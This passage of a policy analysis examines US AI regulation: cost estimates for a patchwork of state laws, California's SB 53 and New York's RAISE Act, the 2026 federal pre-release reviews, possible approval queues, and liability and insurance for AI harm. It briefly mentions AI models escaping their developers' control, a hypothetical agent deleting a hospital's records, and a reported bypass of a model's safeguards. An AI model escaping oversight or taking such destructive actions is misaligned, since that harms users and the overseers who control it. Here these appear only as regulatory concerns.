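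The 713,000 jobs figure rests on a 1 percent fall in productivity, which Crenshaw and Richards call a Common Sense Institute projection. But the institute had taken that number from the James Madison Institute's Florida study, described it as an assumption, and modeled what it would mean for Colorado. The national and Florida figures therefore rest on the same assumption.

Even so, the two estimates are too far apart to both be right about the same loss. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, puts the state's loss at nearly 2 percent of its output. If the whole country lost output at that rate, it would lose roughly $700 billion in 2030, about 13 times the Chamber's figure. Florida has about a sixteenth of the American economy, so its share of the Chamber's loss would be a little over $3 billion, compared with the $38 billion that the institute forecast.

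Differences in method explain some of the gap. The Florida study adds a loss of productivity among individual workers and uses a different economic model. In the Chamber's model, firms first respond to lower productivity by hiring more people to maintain output, so the damage is delayed, and most of it may come after 2030. Oddly, the two studies roughly agree on job losses after adjusting for Florida's size, but they differ on output. Each lost job corresponds to about $700,000 of lost output in Florida and $75,000 nationally, presumably because most of the Florida loss comes from people who keep their jobs and produce less.

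CCIA reproduces a Congressional Budget Office projection that US GDP will be $36.4 trillion in 2030. A loss of $53.7 billion would be about 0.15 percent of that. If $53.7 billion is the loss in a single year, the economy would reach any given size about a month later, assuming the office's long-run growth rate of 1.8 percent a year. If it is a total over several years, the delay would be shorter.

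More fundamentally, the Chamber's exercise doesn't measure the cost of a patchwork. Crenshaw and Richards applied Colorado's law to every state, so their model contains no duplicate or conflicting rules. They estimated the cost of strict rules, and a federal law copied from Colorado's would have cost just as much. Their figures are a reason to dislike Colorado's law, which the state has since repealed.

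CCIA estimates that uniform rules would raise federal tax receipts by $561 billion. It took a Penn Wharton forecast that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035 and multiplied the extra GDP by 17.3 percent, the share that the federal government usually collects. It then credited the entire sum to preemption, which assumes that AI would add nothing to the economy for ten years if states kept their laws. CCIA argues that state laws would delay most of the benefits beyond 2035, but it offers no evidence for a delay that long, and some of the benefits would still arrive by then. If preemption saved a tenth of the gain, the receipts would be $56 billion.

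The other $39 billion comes from cheaper federal contracts. CCIA's research found that AI makes workers who use it 15 percent more productive. If uniform rules led contractors to use AI 20 percent more, productivity would rise 3 percent, and 3 percent of $1.3 trillion in professional services is $39 billion. CCIA gives no source for the 20 percent, and the estimate assumes that contractors would pass all the savings on to the government.

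Official estimates of compliance costs are more careful but not much more dependable. AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025) calls such estimates "notoriously unreliable" and uses California's proposed rules on automated decisions to show why. State economists expected each business to need 240 to 360 hours of programming in the first year. AEI put the ten-year cost at $18 billion to $28 billion using the economists' wage rates and guesses about how many businesses the rules would reach. The estimate rose to $210 billion when AEI assumed that every business under the state's privacy law would have to comply and would hire outside engineers at market rates.

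AEI suspects that official figures are usually too low. To check, it asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate the first-year hours required by a related California rule on risk assessments. Claude and Grok estimated 400 to 580 hours and ChatGPT 90 to 250, compared with the state's estimate of 120. This is thin evidence, as AEI more or less concedes. It also cites better evidence, a federal audit of 200 paperwork estimates, which found that one agency had understated the burden by as much as $270 million and another had overstated it by more than 12 million hours. Errors that large in both directions are a reason to distrust low numbers as well as high ones.

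### PerceptIn and the 17 percent

Costs reported by real companies would be better evidence than estimates from models. The best-known case is PerceptIn, a self-driving vehicle startup. According to the Fortune commentary, it budgeted $10,000 to deal with US AI regulations, spent more than $344,000 per deployment, and went out of business.

The figures come from Wu and Liu (2023), *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization*, and have little to do with American states. Wu and Liu were PerceptIn's chief operating officer and chief executive. The $10,000 was the budget for one pilot project in a European city, where officials asked for a plan covering 40 risk scenarios and each answer led to more questions. The work took 400 days of staff time instead of the planned 20 and cost $200,000. The $344,000 is an average across the company's projects. The paper also describes China, where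 PerceptIn spent $25,000 a month on testing and demonstrations, and Japan, where it counted a $500,000 promotional effort as a compliance cost because it needed to win officials' trust. The paper describes no American state, and it appeared more than a year before Colorado passed its law.

Wu and Liu blamed their troubles on the lack of standard rules. In China, the company had to invent its own testing plan because no rules existed. Wu and Liu recommended an agency modeled on the Food and Drug Administration, with the expertise to judge AI products and guide governments in the United States and abroad. Their case supports the complaint about inconsistent rules but not Sacks's position, because he opposes such an agency.

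The Fortune commentary also says, citing "industry estimates", that compliance adds about 17 percent to the cost of AI systems. That number almost certainly comes from a study that the Brussels think tank CEPS and two partners did for the European Commission when the EU's AI Act was still a draft. They estimated that a product costing €170,000 to develop would cost €29,277 a year to keep compliant, or about 17 percent of the development cost.

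CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) objected to another think tank's use of the 17 percent for all AI spending. CEPS's researchers had meant it for high-risk systems, which they assumed were a tenth of the total, at companies that did none of the required work already. On those assumptions, compliance would cost 1.7 percent of all AI spending, and the true figure would be lower because most companies already do some testing and record-keeping. The European Commission expected compliance to cost up to 4 or 5 percent of investment in high-risk AI, plus 2 to 5 percent for verification.

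Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) are more careful with the 17 percent figure, giving it in *Red Teaming AI Policy* as an upper limit for systems that the AI Act affects. But the act is a single law, so even if the figure were correct, it would measure the cost of strict rules and could not show the cost of fifty states writing different ones.

### Fixed costs and small firms

In *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, Sanders and Schneier (2025) say the complaint about a patchwork of state laws "rings hollow". They argue that makers of cars, children's toys, food and drugs have all coped with local regulation, and that the AI industry includes some of the most valuable companies in the world. Those companies already comply with European rules much more onerous than anything the states have passed. Sanders and Schneier also see a benefit in variety, because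 states can act quickly, try different approaches and give Congress examples to learn from.

Drugs are an awkward example, since a federal agency approves new drugs for the whole country. The Fortune commentary cites drug approval as a success for uniform rules. But it is hard to answer the point that a developer able to spend billions on computing can afford the paperwork for fifty states.

The better reply is Perault's point that fixed compliance costs burden small companies most. Wu and Liu illustrate this with two imaginary companies that each spend $200,000 a year on fixed compliance costs. One has revenue of $2 million, and the other has $20 million, which is small for what they call a tech giant. If the fixed cost triples, the smaller company's operating margin goes from a 13 percent profit to a 7 percent loss, while the larger one's falls from 22 to 20 percent. The Fortune commentary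 presents this as a finding by Harvard Kennedy School researchers (Liu has a Harvard degree), but it is a worked example with invented inputs. The arithmetic is still sound, because the extra $400,000 is a fifth of the smaller company's revenue and only a fiftieth of the larger one's.

It is much less clear how many small firms face a bill like that. Crenshaw and Richards report that 65 percent of small businesses worry about the costs of conflicting state and local laws, and that a third would cut back their use of AI under rules like Colorado's and California's. These are survey answers, and owners may act differently once they see what a rule requires. Crenshaw and Richards imagine a coffee shop owner hesitating to use AI to expand across state lines. Colorado's new law exempts advertising and marketing, and Common Sense Institute did not think the old one would have covered the timing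 of marketing emails either. The owner would, however, have duties if she used software to screen job applicants.

They also cite compliance costs of nearly $16,000 a year for small businesses in California, and warn that the 29.2 million small businesses elsewhere would have to bear such costs to sell in every state. The $16,000 includes privacy and cybersecurity requirements. In the state's earlier assessment, according to AEI, cybersecurity made up $2 billion of roughly $3.4 billion in first-year costs, and automated decisions made up $835 million. That assessment was also based on a total of 52,326 businesses under the privacy law, a tiny fraction of 29.2 million.

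Legislators can reduce the burden on small firms without preempting state laws, by exempting those firms or by putting most of the compliance work on the vendor that sells the tool. Colorado's new law shifts some of the work to vendors. Wu and Liu suggest specialist companies that would handle compliance for many startups and spread the fixed cost among them. These remedies work best when states' requirements duplicate each other. If two states' laws conflicted, a small firm would still have to choose between them, and only Congress or a court could help.

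### Small deployers and the frontier

If the estimates are right, differing state laws make hospitals, landlords and small employers slower to use AI. That would not necessarily shrink the US lead, if the lead means how many months the best American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones, because these organizations do not train the models. Slower adoption could still hold back frontier research, since developers pay for it partly by selling AI to businesses. But even the Chamber's worst case is 0.15 percent of GDP, and customers in other countries would keep buying.

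The costs matter more if leadership means using AI throughout the economy, as Cruz seems to understand it. On that view, the US loses a little leadership whenever a clinic gives up on a diagnostic tool because of the paperwork. That view is reasonable, but businesses take years to adopt technology, so states have time to correct a bad law, as Colorado did before its law took effect.

Paperwork costs frontier AI companies little relative to their revenue. AEI describes a federal proposal, since abandoned, that would have required developers of the most advanced models to report to the Commerce Department every quarter. The department expected the work to take 5,000 hours a year across all developers, or 333 hours each if there were 15. Industry groups called that estimate far too low, and one technology executive put the cost at up to $815,500 a year per company. That is less than 0.2 percent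 of revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, the threshold in the June 2026 draft bill.

A frontier developer would lose months only if it had to wait for something like a test result or a regulator's permission before releasing a model. Neither version of Colorado's law required such a wait, and none of the job and dollar estimates includes one.

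## Safety rules for the most advanced models

Some safety rules require developers to publish information about a frontier model, while others bar its release until a regulator has cleared it. Publishing takes staff time, but clearance can take weeks or months, so the argument that regulation threatens the US lead is much stronger against pre-release approval than against disclosure. California and New York have passed disclosure laws, but the release delays that made news in 2026 came from the federal government.

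### SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have required developers to have safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and a way to fully shut a model down in place before they began training it, so it would have affected research as well as releases. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists other provisions that lawmakers later dropped, including yearly outside audits, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and fines of up to 10 percent of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model that took $500 million of computing to train, those fines could have reached $50 million and then $150 million.

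Newsom signed the successor, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26, or a hundred trillion trillion, arithmetic operations. Fine-tuning and other later training count toward the total, so a company cannot stay below the threshold by training a model in stages. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that five to eight companies currently fall under the law, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

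Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they test for and reduce catastrophic risks, use outside evaluators, protect unreleased models from theft, and manage the dangers of using their own models internally. Harm counts as catastrophic only if it reaches much the same scale as in the June 2026 draft bill (more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage). It must also result from a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

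A company must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" the release of a new frontier model. A large developer's report must summarize its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The law accepts a system card, the document about testing and capabilities that leading labs commonly publish with a new model. No state official has to read the report before the model is released. Neither state explicitly requires any specific test, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*.

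Other duties continue after release. A developer has 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Large developers also send the state a summary of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold still have to report incidents and publish a basic report on each new model, so the exemption Amodei cited is only partial. But the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

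New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and again in amended form on 27 March 2026, uses the same two thresholds as California's law and much of the same wording. The law firm Wiley describes the differences in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules. A company that reports to both states within 72 hours also meets California's deadline, so the reporting deadlines duplicate each other but don't conflict.

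In New York, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file, as Gluck notes. This requirement looks more like a license, but the state does not evaluate the model. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the company normally renews it every two years. The bill that New York's legislature originally passed would have banned the release of any frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm".

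### Fines and delays under the state laws

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. New York's can seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the new office can add $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut New York's main penalties from $10 million and $30 million.

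Anthropic reportedly took in more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Kahn. At that rate, it took in $1 million about every 11 minutes and $3 million in a little over half an hour. A hundred maximum fines in California would have been less than 1 percent of the quarter's revenue.

Fines this small will not slow a leading developer down. They also give it little reason to obey a rule it badly wants to break, which lends some support to the premise that the rules would not prevent much harm. The stronger case for disclosure is that customers, legislators and rival companies can compare a developer's conduct with its published promises. SB 53 also protects certain employees who report a serious danger.

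SB 53 could delay a release indirectly. A large developer that breaks its own framework violates the law, so if the framework commits the company to holding back a dangerous model until safeguards are ready, the state could fine the company for releasing it early. But the company writes the framework itself and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

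There is little evidence that either law has delayed a model's release. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no developer had to delay a release to comply with it in 2026. SB 53 has applied all year. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), a July guide to the duties in force, mentions no delayed releases, although a guide for lawyers might not record them and a company might not announce a two-day delay for paperwork. A long delay would be surprising, since developers can publish the report on the same day as the model and, according to Brookings, much of the law codifies what major companies already claimed to do.

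### The federal review of June 2026

The best-documented delays of 2026, apart from pauses that companies imposed on themselves, began in June. On 2 June Trump signed an order replacing the testing plan he had shelved in May. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls for classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to select.

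Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* records the cut from 90 days to 30, which answered much of the worry about delay. The order counts the 30 days until trusted partners get access, though news reports generally described them as a wait before public release. If the partners then have the model to themselves for two weeks, the public waits about six weeks after the government first sees it. The review adds less than that if it overlaps with testing the company would have done anyway.

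The order does not create any licensing scheme, as Sacks noted. The White House added that it was not overseeing all new models, since that would chill free speech and innovation. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the voluntary design but told Newsday (2026) that giving the NSA director so much discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies such as Anthropic.

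Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic thought that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. It had tested Fable's safeguards with the US government and others for thousands of hours before launch, but this cooperation did not protect it from a recall. Fable 5 was back by 1 July, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

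On 25 June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone the next day. Instead, it started with a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government, and launched broadly on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* to making this kind of process the long-term default. It complied because it thought cooperation was the best route to a wider release within weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

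GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days late, and Anthropic's customers lost access to its best models for 19 days. Two weeks is 5 to 8 percent of a six-to-nine-month lead. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), written while both restrictions were in place, warned that the government's actions threatened to slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell competing models abroad. The delays themselves were too short to have those effects, but foreign customers might still hesitate to build on American models that Washington can switch off overnight.

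Uncertainty is probably the larger problem. The administration finished the details of its voluntary framework in August but was still keeping them secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A month later, Conner was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the framework covered. De Mooy argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that a developer should be able to predict before it finishes training a model whether that model will face review. She adds that the GPT-5.6 case left it unclear when the 30 days start, what justifies an extension and what happens when the time runs out.

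Some critics of this arrangement want more regulation. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the export controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer, which made the review voluntary in name only. The liberal think tank instead wants Congress to give the executive branch a temporary power to block dangerous models, with mandatory disclosure and review by the courts.

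### Proposals to put approval into law

Anthropic made a similar argument two days before the Commerce Department's directive led it to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for its customers. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposed rules for developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The computing threshold is a tenth of California's. These developers would test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. They would publish a risk report at least every six months and regularly have an independent evaluator examine their models and review the report.

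The framework offers lawmakers several ways to block or deter unsafe releases. A government agency could act if a company skipped the required reports or evaluations, if its evaluator was unqualified or lacked enough time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the company's safeguards. The agency could fine the company, bar it from releasing further covered models until it fixed the problem and, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To limit abuse of these powers, lawmakers could require the agency to go to court first, or forbid it from acting on its own opinion of the risk.

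The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares Anthropic's plan to the Federal Aviation Administration's testing of aircraft and contrasts it with OpenAI's, published eight days earlier, under which the evaluator cannot block a release. The aviation comparison makes Anthropic's plan sound slower than it has to be. Under the version in Anthropic's list of options, a developer that had completed its tests and published its reports could release a model without waiting for the agency's permission. Evaluation could still cause delays, since Anthropic says that a mature group of independent evaluators does not yet exist.

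Schiff's MONITOR Act is the clearest case of pre-release approval among the bills now before Congress. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies, where they might follow a model through its training and have less to learn at the end. That could shorten the final wait before release, but the companies would have to let officials watch their most valuable research.

The James Madison Institute prefers to keep testing voluntary. It points out that since 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI have let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release. Drawing on Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier, it suggests that labs could agree to share any model with materially new capabilities a few weeks before release, which would require no new law. The institute fears that a "regulatory choke point" created with good intentions would become a political tool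 for a later administration. The events of June suggest that an administration can create such a choke point without a statute.

| Rule or proposal | Does a release have to wait? | What can the government do? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No, the report is due by the day of release | Seek up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (from 2027) | No, if the developer has a disclosure statement on file | Seek up to $1 million, then $3 million |
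| June 2026 order | Up to 30 days if the developer takes part | Test the model and help choose its first users |
| Anthropic's proposal | No fixed wait, but evaluations must be in order | Fine the developer, block further releases or restrict a released model |
| MONITOR Act | Yes, until the regulator approves | Refuse approval |

### Whether review creates a queue

In August, Sacks switched from warning about an "FDA for AI" to a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans renew their driving licenses, which are known for long lines. He predicted that an AI agency would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval".

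Kahn replies that regulated industries can still be competitive. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety and labor rules, and most people accept that drivers need licenses. This is a fair answer to the claim that regulation always ends in monopoly, but we can learn little from it about waiting times. A restaurant can serve new dishes every week without asking the health department, while a developer that needed approval before release would have to wait for a decision on each new model. The length of the wait would depend on how the agency worked, as two simplified cases show.

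**Illustration 1 (fixed review).** Suppose a developer finishes a new model every 90 days and the government always takes exactly 30 days to review it. Each model comes out 30 days late, but the delay does not accumulate, because the developer works on the next model during the review. If the best public American model would otherwise have been seven months ahead of the best Chinese one, its lead falls to about six months and stays there.

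Even this may overstate the loss, because the developer can keep using the unreleased model in its own research, so its internal lead may not shrink at all. Chinese labs that train on the outputs of released American models would also have to wait the extra month. But the developer would get revenue and user feedback a month later, which could slow its next model a little.

In a second illustration, companies submit 12 models a month and the agency can review only 10. The backlog grows by two models a month and reaches 24 after a year. A model submitted then waits 2.4 months for its review to begin, because the agency must first clear the 24 ahead of it. After two years the backlog is 48 and the wait is 4.8 months. This is the queue Sacks has in mind, and within a few years it could erase a lead of six to nine months.

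The two cases differ partly in the number of reviewers. An agency that hired enough staff after the first year to review 12 models a month would stop the backlog from growing, but new submissions would still wait two months behind the existing 24. To clear the backlog, it would have to review more than 12 a month. Hiring could be difficult because AI companies also want to employ the people qualified to test frontier models.

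The number of models matters as much. If the law in the second illustration covered only eight models a month, the agency would clear its backlog of 24 in a year without hiring anyone. That number is realistic if each of the eight largest companies in Brookings's count submits one model a month. But OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna. If every company did the same and each version needed its own review, the eight companies could submit 24 models a month. The definition of a new model could therefore matter more than the computing threshold. An agency could also review the most capable models first, which would protect the lead but make companies further back wait longer.

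De Mooy offers another way to prevent a queue. She would set a maximum review period and let the developer release the model when that period ends, unless the government invokes a specific legal power to stop it. Under a 30-day limit, a shortage of reviewers could not by itself delay a release beyond 30 days, but some models would be released before anyone had finished checking them. Someone who fears an accident more than a delay might want models held back until their review is finished.

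Finally, a review does far more damage if it stops research as well as release. If the developer in the first illustration had to halt all work on its next model during each 30-day review, a 90-day cycle would take 120 days, and the developer would fall about three months further behind schedule every year. If Chinese labs kept their pace, a lead of six to nine months would be gone in two or three years, even without a queue.

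None of the rules in the table requires such a halt. SB 1047 and the June directive to Anthropic came closer. SB 1047 would have required developers to meet its safety requirements before they began training. The directive applied to Anthropic's foreign employees as well as its customers, so it barred some staff from using the company's two most advanced models.

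## Liability for AI harm

Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, applies after something has gone wrong, whereas testing rules and release approvals apply before. A developer facing liability can therefore still release a model whenever it likes. Liability can slow a release only by making the developer afraid of lawsuits.

How much an AI developer should fear liability depends on the legal standard. Under negligence, a developer pays if its failure to take reasonable care caused the harm. If an AI agent wiped a hospital's records, the hospital would have to show that the developer had skipped a precaution a careful developer would have taken, such as testing how the agent used delete commands. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for the lost records even if it had tested the agent thoroughly. In ordinary product cases, the injured person must still prove that a defect caused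 the injury, as Stolzer (1998) explains in *The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994*. Some proposals for AI drop that requirement too.

A safe harbor protects a company from lawsuits if the company meets conditions set in advance. For example, the developer of a tool that reads X-rays might be immune when a doctor relies on a mistaken reading, provided the developer had published the tool's known weaknesses.

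Those who see regulation as the main threat argue that open-ended liability deters companies more than a known rule does. A developer can budget for the maximum fine under California's SB 53, but it cannot know what a jury will award several years from now. Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, also varies considerably from state to state, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes, so developers have no single body of law to study. Investors may then plan for the worst case, and a cautious company may keep a useful product off the market. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the AI LEAD Act, a bill to let people sue AI developers, would set American AI back.

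Supporters of that bill also worry about unpredictable liability. According to the bill's findings, reproduced by Congress.wiki, such liability endangers entire industries, and a federal standard would give developers the certainty to keep innovating.

### Light aircraft

The best historical evidence for the reply is the decline of American small-plane manufacturing. Manufacturers shipped about 18,000 general aviation aircraft (roughly, everything except airliners and military planes) in 1978 and 928 in 1994. Cessna decided in the mid-1980s to stop making piston-engine planes, and Piper entered bankruptcy in 1991. AIN's *Remembering GARA* (2024) says that many factors contributed to the decline but that most people in the industry blamed product liability.

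Light aircraft last for decades, and according to Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), their makers could be sued over any plane they had ever made. Buyers of new planes paid for claims about old ones. The National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) called liability a major contributor to the near end of piston-plane production and the biggest obstacle to reviving it. The industry had exported at least 30 percent of its aircraft, so the US also lost a source of foreign earnings. New technology could have made planes safer, but manufacturers were building hardly any new planes that could use it.

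Congress responded in 1994 with the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which barred most suits against manufacturers over small aircraft more than 18 years old. Shipments tripled to 2,816 by 2000. Congress's auditors called the law the "most significant contributor" to the recovery, according to FlightGlobal's *Congressional watchdog says legislation has helped GA manufacturing to recover*, though they also credited a strong economy and the popularity of shared plane ownership. The aviation journalist Graham Warwick reported that the manufacturers' association claimed more than 25,000 new jobs in the first five years.

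Liability may not have caused most of the decline. Shipments in 2000 were still only 16 percent of the 1978 figure. Before the law passed, Cessna alone had promised more than 2,000 piston planes a year, according to Aviation Consumer, but five years later the association's members together were shipping little more than 1,500. The encyclopedia entry *General Aviation Revitalization Act* points to a shift in the market from owner-flown planes to professionally piloted ones. It also cites a Cessna executive who told the Senate in 1997 that the company's liability costs had not fallen.

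The decline in sales itself raised the liability cost per plane. By the 1980s, claims and legal defense cost the industry about $210 million a year. That would have been about $12,000 per plane if spread over 18,000 new planes, but it was $84,000 for each of the roughly 2,500 shipped in 1985, which fits the manufacturers' own estimates of $70,000 to $100,000. So even if sales first fell for some other reason, the cost per plane would have jumped, pushing up prices and driving away more buyers. Liability probably made the collapse much worse, but these figures don't prove that it started the collapse.

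The comparison between aircraft and AI is also loose. A Cessna built in 1955 could still crash in 1985, long after the company had lost control of it. An AI company replaces its models every few months and can correct or withdraw one that runs on its own servers. Open-weight models are more like old planes, because a developer cannot recall copies already downloaded. And Congress rescued the aircraft makers with a time limit on lawsuits that left them liable for their newer planes.

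### Whether liability is cheap when accidents are unlikely

Liability costs little for a company that never hurts anyone. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) responds to the worry that liability would harm innovation by arguing that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. This is awkward for supporters of the argument who think serious accidents are improbable, because they should then expect liability for them to be cheap. For example, a frontier developer with a one in a thousand chance each year of causing $5 billion of harm would have an expected liability of $5 million a year, a very small expense for such a company.

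Supporters of the reply answer that companies also pay to defend themselves against weak claims, and that the number of those claims depends on how often people blame a product, whether or not it was at fault. *Waypoints Looking Back*, from the pilots' association AOPA, describes a $4.5 million suit against Cessna and some of its suppliers after a pilot crashed while drunk. The case settled for $50,000 after four years of litigation. If a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users attracted a thousand such suits a year, settlements alone would cost $50 million, ten times the expected cost of the disaster in the example above. A frontier developer could easily afford that, but a startup might not survive a single four-year case.

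Juries are a second source of cost because, under a negligence standard, two juries may disagree about whether the same precautions were reasonable. Strict liability removes that question, so outcomes are somewhat easier to predict, but developers lose more often. The size of the award is uncertain under either standard. This unpredictability is also worst for small firms, because large companies can absorb a bad verdict among many good ones.

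The best answer is that someone can believe a model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself and still expect criminals to use it for harm. Whether the developer is liable for that harm depends on how legislators write the law. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published its *Strict Liability Model Bill* for states. The bill would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, and victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or the "absence of human control". A developer could therefore owe damages for an attack that a human directed. The bill would also allow class actions and void contracts that shift the cost to someone else. Andrew Ng's objection to holding the maker of a general tool responsible for what others do with it would apply fully to this bill.

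The inference is therefore sound for a narrow law that makes large developers pay for serious accidents. But a broad law that covers every AI product and its misuse could be expensive even if no model caused a disaster by itself.

Some officials who oppose new AI rules favor liability for this reason. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on 15 September 2026 that making creators liable was the "best way to guarantee safety", and he accused the labs of asking for an exemption (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). Bracken notes that Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver for safety conversations between companies. This sounds like relief from antitrust law, and it would not have stopped injured people from suing. However, OpenAI had earlier backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm from AI.

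### Harms larger than the company

A week later Bessent described the exemption he opposed more starkly, asking CNBC's viewers to imagine labs that warned of a 10 percent chance of extinction and also wanted to be free of liability (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). But liability would do very little to reduce that risk, since extinction would leave nobody to sue. It also works poorly for much smaller catastrophes.

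A company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer with $100 billion of assets causes $1 trillion of harm. Its victims can recover at most a tenth of their losses, and its shareholders lose only what they have invested. If the chance of the accident was 1 percent, the expected loss to the public was $10 billion, but the expected loss to the company was only $1 billion. A precaution that cost $3 billion and removed the danger would have been a bargain for the public. A company that looked only at its legal exposure would have turned it down. (A much higher stock market value would not change this much, because the share price would collapse after such an accident.)

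The law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, he points out that once a harm is large enough to bankrupt a company and exhaust its insurance, the company has no financial reason to care if the harm gets larger.

This limit weakens arguments on both sides of the dispute. It means that a developer's liability is never unlimited, contrary to what critics of liability fear. It also weakens Thierer's case for relying on existing law about defective products.

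### Insurance and punitive damages

Weil still argues, in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), that liability should be the main tool of AI policy. He was responding to three scholars who saw it as a way to fill gaps until regulators acted. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) summarizes his framework as a combination of strict liability, compulsory insurance and punitive damages.

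Developers would have to buy more insurance as their models gained more dangerous capabilities. An insurer that stood to lose billions would want to inspect a model before covering it, and could charge less to a developer that took precautions. The developer would then pay some of the cost of a risky release in advance.

If the law required AI developers to carry liability insurance, insurers might refuse to sell it. By the late 1980s, many insurers would no longer sell product liability cover to American makers of light aircraft, despite decades of accident records. No such records exist for AI catastrophes. If nobody offered the required policy, developers could not release their models, and if only one or two insurers offered it, they would decide which models came out. People who oppose requiring a government agency's approval before release might also object to requiring an insurer's.

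*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers according to their risk. Governments already back insurance for terrorism and nuclear power. The proposal works only if someone can price the risk accurately, and it would give taxpayers the responsibility that Bessent wants to leave with the labs. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) instead proposes a mutual insurer, owned by the frontier companies, that would enforce safety standards and have members review one another's incidents. The companies know the technology better than any outside underwriter, but they could agree on standards that suit themselves, and a large enough disaster could bankrupt the insurer as well.

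Punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, are the more original part of Weil's plan. He proposes that courts award them when a small accident shows that a developer risked a much larger one. Suppose a release has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $100 million, and a one in ten chance of causing a near miss, a minor accident that ends up in court. If the court adds $1 billion in punitive damages after each near miss, the developer pays an average of $100 million per release, equal to the expected loss. The developer pays this before a catastrophe happens, while it is still solvent.

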